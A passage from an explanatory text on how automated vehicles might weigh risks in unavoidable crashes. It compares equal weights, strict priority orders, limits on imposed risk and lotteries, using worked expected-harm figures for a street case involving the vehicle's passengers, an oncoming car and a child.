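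Equal weights are the natural default because they require no judgment about whose harm matters more, and anyone who proposes other weights should have to justify them. But equal weights give no extra priority to people who already face more danger, and using them still means adding up different people's claims, which is disputed.

A **strict priority order** uses ranks instead of weights. In the street case, the child's expected harm is 1.57 whether the vehicle hits the wall or the oncoming car, so the vehicle moves on to the second rank and spares the oncoming car. If the child's expected harm were 1.58 at the wall, the vehicle would hit the oncoming car, exposing that car's occupants to a harm of 15.12 to spare the child 0.01. Any sensible version therefore needs a tolerance, and someone must decide what difference in harm to the child is too small to matter.

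**Limits on imposed risk** protect individuals from being sacrificed for a better overall result. Poszler and colleagues combine two such limits. In their example, if a person's estimated harm is above 0.8, the probability of the collision must not exceed 0.6, and if the probability is above 0.8, the harm must not exceed 0.7. They mention radiation protection as a model. In that field, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes limiting both each person's dose and the total dose, and giving the individual limits priority.

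In the street case, a limit that protects only people outside the vehicle works over a wide range of values, but it doesn't protect the passengers. If the limit protects everybody, small changes to it matter much more. A limit of 13 rules out only the oncoming-car option, a limit of 12.6 leaves only the child option, and a limit of 12 rules out every option. The vehicle needs another rule for cases where every option is over the limit, which are common in dilemmas. Poszler and colleagues suggest setting such figures through expert deliberation and surveys. A limit set that way also faces the circularity objection, unless it has independent support.

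Lotteries come closest to doing without numbers. The philosopher John Taurek argued for tossing a coin even when the choice is between saving one person and saving five, because it gives all six an equal chance. But in the street case, giving each action an equal chance doesn't give the road users equal risks. The expected harms are 7.37 for the automated vehicle's passengers, 5.60 for the oncoming car and 5.24 for the child. If the software listed two ways of hitting the wall as separate actions, the chance of hitting the wall would rise from a third to a half.

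To equalise the expected harms, the vehicle would have to hit the oncoming car 36.6% of the time, the child 42.6% and the wall 20.8%. Each party's expected harm would then be 6.25, for a total of 18.75, compared with 14.21 if the vehicle always hit the wall. People in the oncoming car would also sometimes be harmed because of a danger they had no part in creating.

A lottery is easier to defend when two people face the same harm and neither caused the danger, because then nobody suffers a worse injury for the sake of fairness. But estimated harms are almost never exactly equal, so the developers would have to decide how close the estimates must be for the vehicle to draw lots.
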